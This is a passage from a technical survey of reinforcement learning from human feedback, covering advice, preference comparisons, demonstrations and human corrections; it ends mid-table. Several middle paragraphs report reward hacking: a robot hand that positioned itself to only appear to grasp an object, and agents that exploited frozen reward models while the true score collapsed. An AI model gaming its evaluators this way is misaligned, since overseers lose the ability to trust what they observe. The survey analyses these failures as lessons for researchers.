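Advice comes before the action, so the agent doesn't have to work out which past action the person meant, but it must decide when to follow the advice. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, Frazier and Riedl (2019) let the agent consult its adviser only when it had little confidence in its own choice.

The agent had to cross a Minecraft map to reach a character on the far side. The route ran through a corridor of hedges where many places looked the same, so the agent often couldn't tell from the image alone which way to turn. A program acted as the adviser, giving advice on 5% or 1% of steps. The advice was either all correct or half random.

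Agents with an adviser learned much faster than an agent without one, even though the unaided agent was allowed 1,500 actions per episode instead of 1,000. More frequent and more accurate advice helped more, but even the half-random advice was better than none. Agents also learned faster if they followed each piece of advice for two steps, which carried them through stretches of the corridor where they would otherwise have wandered.

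The result is weaker evidence about bad human advice than it seems. Random suggestions are sometimes right by chance, so more than half of the "inaccurate" advice was correct, and the errors followed no consistent pattern. A person who had misread the map would give the same wrong advice at the same corner every time. The environment also rewarded the agent for entering the corridor, leaving it and reaching the character, so the agent could learn which advice to ignore.

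### Delay, fatigue and when to ask

People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent makes less than one move per second. But the TurtleBot chooses an action every 33 milliseconds, so it takes another 6 to 24 actions before the person presses the button.

TAMER divides the credit for a rating among recent actions according to how likely it is that the person was rating each one. In Mountain Car, each action lasted about 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any rating delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a rating arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

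COACH assigns the rating to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier and gives decreasing amounts of credit to older actions. The best delay depends on the task. For the TurtleBot it was six steps, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep networks and Minecraft, used a delay of one step, or just over a second.

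Live feedback also requires the person's full attention for as long as the agent is learning. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it essential for practical use that the agent doesn't have to wait for the person and the person doesn't have to be there all the time. Most later work therefore trains a reward model on judgments of recorded behaviour, often comparisons of short clips. Work on live feedback has continued, partly to reduce how much is needed. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi describe an agent that asks for help only when its own estimates of an action's value disagree.

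Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, base the decision on progress instead. Their agent asks for help if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It has a fixed budget of questions and has to wait a while after each one. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube, with a program giving the answers:

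| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of the question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% |

Asking for help at random worked as well as asking when progress stalled. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, where help is useful at almost any moment. Even asking at every step took only 1.33 questions per success, so better timing could save little effort. They also state that their reward, which adds the feedback and subtracts a penalty for each question, follows the principles of potential-based shaping. But their formula doesn't require these added terms to be differences in potential, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't automatically apply.

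Another way to reduce the person's effort is to read their reactions from brain activity. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot arm. The recordings were made with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track blood flow in the brain. They trained a program to tell from four seconds of signal whether the robot's action was good. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was between 0.67 and 0.72.

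Santaniello and colleagues used the program's verdicts in three ways to train a new agent. Adding them to the reward made little or no difference. Using them to decide which stored steps to replay more often helped a little, and using them to adjust the agent's estimates of its actions' value helped most. This last gain shrank when they added errors to the verdicts, which suggests it came from the brain signal. The verdicts helped only if the agent received them early in training.

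The signal may not reflect what the people themselves thought of the robot. The program learned from labels based on what a near-optimal policy would have done, so it could only learn to recover judgments already available from that policy. The experiment also didn't compare brain signals with an ordinary button.

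## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

A reward model fitted to a person's comparisons of short recordings can score behaviour that the person never sees. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work for deep networks. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward. Many later methods keep their training loop and change one part of it.

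### The loop

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a policy-gradient method updates its policy to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recordings and chooses pairs of them.
3. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pairs nobody could judge.
4. The program refits the reward model to the answers.
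5. The agent continues training on the new reward model, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

These steps run in parallel, so the agent never waits for an answer. Questions are most frequent at the beginning. In the robot tasks, a quarter of them were about an agent that had not learned anything yet, and the rate of questions had halved by the two-millionth step.

Choosing a clip length involves a compromise, because longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. People also need some time to understand what is happening in even a short clip, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

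Most of the judges were contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. They also had a short guide to each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the main criterion was movement to the right, with height used to break ties. This guide is nearly a reward function in words, so the results on these tasks show that comparisons can convey a goal somebody has already spelled out. They are weaker evidence that comparisons work when judges have to figure out the goal for themselves.

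Christiano and colleagues also removed clues about the goal from the environments. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task without any feedback, so they let those episodes continue after a fall. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

### From answers to a reward

Let R₁ be the sum of the reward model's scores over the first clip, and R₂ the sum over the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

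$$P=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the earlier choice formula with two options and β = 1. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

The program looks for the reward model that makes the answers people gave as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

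$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big[\mu\log P+(1-\mu)\log(1-P)\big]$$

Here μ is 1 if the person picked the first clip, 0 if they picked the second and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2.0 for the first clip and 1.0 for the second. Then the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is P = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick the second.

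The loss also determines how far each answer moves the scores. Its slope with respect to R₁ is P − 1 when the person picks the first clip and P when they pick the second. In the example, the expected answer gives R₁ an upward push of 0.27, and the surprising one gives it a downward push of 0.73. R₂ gets an equal push in the opposite direction. Every step in a clip receives the same push, because the person doesn't indicate which moment decided their choice. The network can learn which moments matter only from many pairs in which some moments recur and others don't.

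People sometimes press the wrong key even when the difference is obvious, but the plain formula gives such a slip almost no probability. If the sums differ by 10, one slip produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random and replaced P with 0.9P + 0.05, which limits the loss from any slip to about 3.

They also trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their normalised scores. To choose questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most.

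### Results on robots and Atari games

The robot experiments covered eight MuJoCo tasks. With 700 human answers per task, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although their progress was less steady. Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated teacher that always picked the clip with more true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 of its answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

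Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. The exception was Ant, where human answers were clearly more useful. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human answers per game. With a simulated teacher, agents matched or came close to the performance of agents trained on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as those trained with the simulated teacher, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.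 In the racing game Enduro, human answers produced a better agent than the true score did. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom receives any reward from the true score, but people also gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback. The broad finding that a few hundred to a few thousand answers can replace a reward function is much better supported than any claim about whether answers from people or programs work better on a particular task.

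In Atari, the judges compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw 275,000 steps, only about 0.55% of the 50 million the agent took. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and the human time per task ranged from half an hour to five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

They then taught behaviours that had no existing reward function, this time giving the feedback themselves. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers given in under an hour. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 answers to drive level with other cars, though changes in the background confused it. The evidence for these behaviours is video because there was no true score to report.

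### Mistakes the loop can and cannot correct

When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the beginning of training, the agents did poorly. A reward model fitted to early clips covers only the situations an unskilled agent reaches. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations where the model's scores are guesses, and it seeks out those with high scores. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, so the same rally could repeat endlessly. If the judges had been asked for more comparisons during training, they would have seen those rallies.

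Other tests used a simulated teacher and changed one part of the method at a time. On the robot tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips. Fitting the reward model to exact numerical scores also worked much worse on these tasks than fitting it to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot. In Atari, neither scores nor comparisons were consistently better.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the judges can't see the mistake. In a blog post about the project, the team described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The judges watched from a single camera, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the episode in a collection of surprising results from machine learning. The judges preferred clips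 that looked like a grasp, the reward model learned to score that appearance highly, and the agent produced it, so each part of the loop had done its job. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error. The team fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Getting by with fewer labels

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addresses two inefficiencies in learning from human comparisons. An untrained agent moves at random, so the first questions ask people to compare random movements, and their answers provide little information. Policy-gradient methods discard their data after using it, so the agent needs far more experience and the person has to supervise a longer training run.

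To make the early questions more useful, PEBBLE lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before asking any. During this time, the agent receives an intrinsic reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th most similar state it has visited. This distance is small in familiar states, so the agent gets more reward for reaching new ones. By the time the questions start, the clips show varied, more coherent movements.

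To reuse old data, PEBBLE trains the agent with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer. Each step in the buffer is stored with the reward model's score, which goes out of date when the model changes. PEBBLE therefore rescores the entire buffer after every update of the reward model.

On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher matched SAC trained on the true reward. A PPO version of the 2017 method didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even though it received at least as many answers. On Quadruped, a four-legged walker, rescoring the buffer improved performance a lot, and exploring first improved it further.

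Lee and colleagues also gave feedback themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, and Quadruped learned to wave a leg from 200. They found that the hand-written reward for Walker, a two-legged robot, gave top scores to an agent that walked on one leg. They used 200 answers to train Walker to use both legs.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of human judgments needed by also training the reward model on pairs that nobody has judged. The reward model labels these pairs itself, and a label is used only if the model's predicted probability for it is above 0.99 or, for some tasks, 0.999. For a probability of 0.99, the clips' summed rewards have to differ by about 4.6. A threshold of 0.95 let in too many wrong labels and hurt performance. SURF also randomly trims the clips in each judged pair and keeps the person's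 answer, assuming that slightly shorter or shifted clips wouldn't change it. Each technique helped on its own, and using both helped most.

| Method | Task | Who answered | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | Eight MuJoCo tasks | Contractors; a researcher on two tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Original loop | Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 each | From failure in Qbert to beating the true score in Enduro |
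| Original loop | Hopper backflip | The researchers | 900 | Repeated backflips |
| PEBBLE | Hopper backflip | The researchers | 50 | A backflip |
| PEBBLE | Three locomotion tasks | A program | 1,400 | Matched the true reward |
| PEBBLE | Opening a window with a robot arm | A program | 2,500 | About the same as the true reward |
| SURF | Opening a window with a robot arm | A program | 400 | Matched the true reward |
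| SURF | Walking, from camera images | A program | 200 | About the same as the true reward |

The drop from 2,500 answers to 400 is a fair comparison of methods on one task, but the answers came from a program that never made a mistake. The drop from 900 to 50 for the backflip used answers from people, but neither team scored the backflips, so their quality may differ.

Choosing better questions to ask people has saved less human effort than one might expect, although the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) treats the choice as a key part of these methods. The ideal question is the one whose answer would improve the agent most. Finding it would require averaging over everything the retrained agent might do, so programs use simpler measures to choose questions.

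One measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5. Another is disagreement between several reward models. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that the first clip in a pair is preferred, while for a second pair they all give 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so both have an entropy of one bit. But the second pair may be a tie, in which case the answer would be random. *Information gain* corrects for this by subtracting the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of their average prediction, which gives 0.35 bits for the first pair and zero for the second.

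In the original experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks than choosing at random. Lee and colleagues found that choosing by either entropy or disagreement beat random choice on Quadruped but not on two simpler robots. Exploring before the first question and reusing old data look like the more dependable savings. Another option is to start the agent from human demonstrations, as in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

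### Different rewards, same answers

Even unlimited human comparisons can leave the reward undetermined. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two 25-step clips by 50 each, so the predicted preference stays the same.

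Adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm if all episodes have the same length. But suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step turns the loss into a gain of 1, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal. Both rewards fit every possible comparison equally well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that this problem is partly why researchers so often make every episode the same length.

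They also give an example in which chance causes the problem. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and the agent should take it, but if a win is worth 9, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should refuse. A person who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so the agent cannot learn from their answers which policy is right.

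A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward function than one who never does, because the rate of mistakes depends on the difference in reward between the options. In practice this may not help much, because the mistakes can be so rare. With β = 1, the person would prefer the safe action to the win about 2 times in 100,000 if the win has a reward of 11, and about 12 times in 100,000 if it has a reward of 9.

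### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

The standard formula assumes that people compare the rewards within the two clips. Knox and colleagues argue that people compare how good the decisions were. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because only the second includes a penalty for touching the wall, but most people would probably prefer the second.

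Their alternative is based on *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, and without discounting, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[\text{reward in the clip}+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

V* is the return that the best policy would get from a given state. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is ten steps away, so V* is −10 at the start. A clip in which the agent takes two steps towards the goal has a total reward of −2 and ends where V* is −8, so its regret is zero. A clip in which the agent takes two steps away from the goal also has a total reward of −2 but ends where V* is −12, so its regret is 4. The summed-reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret model uses the difference in regret in the same Bradley–Terry formula and gives the first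 clip a 98% chance.

When actions have uncertain results, regret measures the quality of a decision regardless of luck, so buying a losing lottery ticket and buying a winning one have the same regret. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the best policies, even if the person never makes a mistake.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by having Mechanical Turk workers compare clips of a delivery van on a 10×10 grid. The workers first learned the rewards as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model predicted these answers best, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. But a model would get a loss of 0.57 by giving the answer the person gave a probability of about 57%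 each time, so regret left much of people's behaviour unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour clips that led to better situations.

With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 answers or more, both models always did. These results relied on a second batch of pairs that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model led to policies worse than acting at random.

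The reasons for assuming that people compare clips by summed reward are mostly practical. Agents trained from human answers under this assumption succeeded on robot tasks and Atari games, and the assumption requires no knowledge of the best policy. The successes with simulated teachers are not evidence of how people choose, because those programs pick the clip with more reward by design. Even the human contractors in the 2017 work were told to judge only what happened in the clip, which pushed them towards summed reward.

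Regret is harder to use, because computing it requires finding the best policy for each reward the program considers. Knox and colleagues approximated this with a set of policies prepared in advance, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder for a robot with a camera. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when they don't know the task well. The two models agree when both clips begin in the same state and run to the end of the episode, if actions have predictable results. A designer who can show people whole attempts from the same starting position can therefore avoid part of the problem.

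*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program is designed as if they judge by summed reward. The network then learns each action's advantage relative to the best policy, and the program uses it as a reward. The best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent that maximises an exact estimate still finds the best policy. This may be one reason the standard method works as well as it does. But if an added constant raises the best actions' scores slightly above zero, the agent again gains by putting off the end of the episode.

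### Comparing groups and naming the criterion

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface for comparing groups of behaviours. It shows all the agent's recent behaviours at once, in a tree where similar movements share a branch. The user puts clips or whole branches into two groups and marks one group as better. The program suggests which groups to compare, but the user can choose others.

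In an evaluation with experts, the interface collected 86.7% more preferences than judging one pair at a time. In a separate simulation study covering six robot tasks, it raised the agents' final return by 69.34%. The simulation doesn't show how much agents would improve with real users, who might group clips carelessly, and a single wrong group judgment can affect many clips.

A bigger change is to let people choose the criteria for comparison. Suppose a robot has to move toast to a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it uses its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Two people may disagree about which attempt is better overall, or one person may answer differently on different days. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people instead name criteria in their own words, such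 as "speed" or "carefulness", and choose the better attempt on each one.

A single reward model takes a recording and the name of a criterion as input and returns a score. It minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the criteria. Because it builds on a pretrained vision-language model, it can treat "speed" and "fast" as similar requests. The policy then takes the scores on all the chosen criteria as input and learns to reproduce the recorded actions that go with them. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. The robot can then make new attempts for people to judge, and the process repeats.

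On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method succeeded more often than the next best by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The simulated results were more mixed:

| Simulated task | Named criteria | Overall preference, same number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Putting two objects in the right containers (success rate) | 0.84 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.06 |
| Putting a nut on the right-hand peg quickly (throughput) | 1.19 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
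| Same policy, asked to use the left-hand peg (throughput) | 1.24 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |

The difference on the first task is within the margin of error. The peg task tested whether the policy could combine criteria, because the recordings showed fast placements only on the left and slow ones on the right. The policy learned to place the nut quickly on the right, which nobody had demonstrated.

For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair, on 41 differently worded criteria. Torne and colleagues report that each answer took about 50% less time than an overall preference, because people could give several answers after viewing a pair once. At five answers per pair, each pair still took about two and a half times as long as it would have with one overall preference. People's criteria also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning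 to fold shorts, they first asked whether each fold happened and later looked for wrinkles.

Naming the criteria leaves the robot's user to decide how to trade them off when choosing the target scores. Torne and colleagues list this choice as a limitation. The policy also works with a fixed list of criteria, so adding one requires more training.

Some differences in how a robot does a task don't make one attempt better than another. For example, whether it should grasp a cup high or low depends on what the user asked for. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels demonstrations with the style they show instead of comparing them. A model learns to recognise each style from labelled tasks, then labels demonstrations of a new task. On a real robot, policies trained this way followed the requested style in 92.5% of trials,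 compared with 52.5% for policies that adapted to the new task without style labels. The demonstrations of the new task still have to include each style, because the model can only label recorded behaviour.

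## Starting from demonstrations and correcting the agent

Someone who can do the task can record themselves doing it before the agent starts acting. The simplest way to use the recordings is to train the agent to copy them. If the resulting agent isn't good enough, the designer can correct it where it fails, give the recordings to a reinforcement learning algorithm as experience, or infer a reward from them.

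### Copying the recordings

*Behavioural cloning* trains the policy to predict which action the person took at each recorded step. The loss is

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

A recorded action adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training needs no reward and no interaction with the environment.

The weakness of this method is that the loss covers only situations the person reached. Suppose the copy picks a wrong action 1% of the time in familiar situations. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere that no recording covers, and every later action is wrong too. The expected number of wrong actions in an episode of T steps is then

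$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-0.99^{\,t}\big)$$

The expected number of errors is then 0.53 for 10 steps, 1.97 for 20 and 37 for 100. If the copy could recover from each mistake immediately, the figures would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1. So in the worst case, doubling the length of a short episode nearly quadruples the expected number of errors.

### Correcting the copy

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects answers for the situations that the copy itself reaches:

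1. Train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the person which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the recordings, retrain on everything and repeat.

The loss is the same as before, but the data now shows how to recover from the policy's own mistakes. In the key-and-door world, a careful player never walks past the key, so only the corrections show what to do after walking past it.

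It is awkward for a person to label a saved camera image with the right action when that action is a small movement of a robot arm. In HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, the person watches the robot and takes over when it does badly, and the program adds their actions to the data. With both methods, the policy only learns to imitate, so it can't learn that a different action would have worked better.

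### Keeping the recordings in the replay buffer

Reinforcement learning can improve on the recordings because it evaluates actions by their results. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) trains a network to estimate the expected return Q(s, a) of each action. For each stored step, it moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where r is the reward received and s′ the next state. This works whoever chose the action, so the recordings can sit in the replay buffer beside the agent's own experience. The program deletes the agent's oldest steps when the buffer is full but never deletes the recordings.

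Recordings alone leave a gap, because they contain only the actions the person chose. If the network overestimates an action the person never took, nothing in the recordings corrects it. DQfD therefore adds a second loss for recorded steps:

$$J_E=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+m(a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the person's action, and m(a) is zero for a_E and a fixed margin for every other action. With a margin of 1, if the person's action has an estimated value of 3.0 and the best alternative 2.5, the loss is (2.5 + 1) − 3.0 = 0.5. The loss falls to zero once the value of the person's action exceeds that of the best alternative by at least the margin.

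### Inferring a reward

DQfD needs a reward. If there isn't one, *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain the recordings. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "is holding the key". The program trains an agent on the current weights, compares how often each feature occurs in the recordings and in the agent's behaviour, and updates the weights:

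$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(f_{\text{person}}-f_{\text{agent}})$$

If the person holds the key in every recording and the agent holds it in 10% of episodes, the weight on that feature rises by 0.9α. The updates stop when the frequencies match.

*Adversarial imitation* replaces the hand-chosen features with a network that estimates the probability D(s, a) that a step came from the person. The network minimises −log D on the person's steps and −log(1 − D) on the agent's. The agent can then receive −log(1 − D) as its reward, which is 2.3 for a step with D = 0.9 and 0.11 for one with D = 0.1. Both methods require the agent to practise in the environment. They reward it for resembling the person, so they give it little incentive to outperform the person.

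### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Comparisons can supply the reason that demonstrations leave out. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues first trained an agent on three to nine recorded episodes per game. They then ran the same comparison loop as Christiano and colleagues, but with DQfD as the learning algorithm. Training lasted 50 million steps and used up to 6,800 comparisons. In one version, the program also paired clips from the early agent with clips from the recordings and marked the recordings as better, which added 1,000 labels without taking any human time.

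A simulated teacher answered the questions in most of the experiments, including those in this table:

| Game | Average score of the person | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | More answers did not help | 35,000 | 106,000 |
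| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat copying the demonstrations alone in every game except Private Eye, and in six games it did so even with the fewest labels. In Pong, the demonstrator lost by an average of 8 points, but the agent learned to win by 19. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned from the demonstrations unless the automatic labels were included.

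Adding demonstrations to comparisons helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. The first three games are hard to explore, so without demonstrations the agent rarely reaches anything worth comparing. In Q*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, improved performance significantly. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the person played worse than the agent could learn to play.

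Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Labeling 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at 750 an hour, while the five recorded episodes of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes.

Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors make the comparisons. The contractors' answers worked about as well as the simulated teacher's in most games, better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. About 5% to 10% of their answers were also mistakes, but this mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge.

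To test whether a finished reward model could train a new agent without more comparisons, the team froze the model from the best run of each game and used it to train an agent from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than those trained while the model was still learning, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In these three games, the agents found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly, so the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. During normal training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, and a judge can mark it down. Persistent reward hacking occurred only with frozen models. Like the endless Pong rallies in the 2017 experiments, this result is a reason to keep collecting comparisons throughout training.

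The team also found by accident that recorded demonstrations have to closely match what the agent sees. They had blacked out the score on the screen, but the blacked-out area was in a slightly different position in the recordings than in the agent's images. This cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### Learning Minecraft from videos

Huge numbers of Minecraft videos are online, but they don't include the keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used a separate network to fill in the missing actions. They paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse, then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train the network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. On new recordings, it got 90.6% of key presses right. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one because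 the later frames show the result. If a log appears in the inventory, the player was probably hitting a tree.

The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of video, selected from 270,000 hours found online. The team used behavioural cloning to train a policy on the labelled video. The policy learned to chop trees and make planks, and it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further cloning on videos of the first minutes of the game, it learned to make stone tools.

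Reinforcement learning produced the largest improvement. Starting from the cloned policy, Baker and colleagues trained an agent that could make diamond tools, the first reported to do so. Pre-training mattered because collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions. An agent that randomly chooses "attack" half the time would do this with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, about one in 10¹⁸. The cloned policy already chops trees, so its trial and error starts from useful behaviour.

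Dreamer 4, the 2025 agent that got diamonds without playing the game during training, used a hundredth as much data as VPT and substantially outperformed the VPT agent that was also trained without playing. Hafner and colleagues also found that practising inside the learned simulation worked better than behavioural cloning. Dreamer 4 reached its diamond rate of 0.7% by learning from recordings alone, so agents that can also practise in the game could do better. Researchers still use the task as a test. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) divides mining a diamond from scratch into ten milestones and sets a longer task that continues to defeating the Ender Dragon.

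### Correcting a robot while it learns

On a real robot, each attempt takes time and can break something, so a person usually has to be there anyway. HIL-SERL, the system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, puts that person's time to use:

1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on them supplies the reward: 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It is usually over 95% accurate, and the team collects more images if it makes repeated mistakes.
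2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot starts practising. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse for a few steps and then lets go.
4. The program saves the operator's steps in both the demonstration buffer and the buffer of the robot's experience. The robot's own steps go only into the second.
5. A separate process draws half of each training batch from each buffer. It updates the value estimates from the rewards, and updates the policy to choose actions with higher estimated values.
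6. The operator intervenes less as the robot improves, until it needs no help.

Like DQfD, this is an *off-policy* algorithm, so it can learn from the operator's steps. HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the operator's actions, but this algorithm uses the reward to evaluate them, just as it does the robot's own. The robot can therefore learn to do the task better than the operator.

Luo, Xu and colleagues compared the two methods with the same number of episodes and a similar amount of intervention. They couldn't usefully intervene in Jenga whipping or object flipping, so for those tasks they compared HIL-SERL with plain behavior cloning from 50 and 200 demonstrations.

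| Task | Training time (hours) | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation → HIL-SERL |
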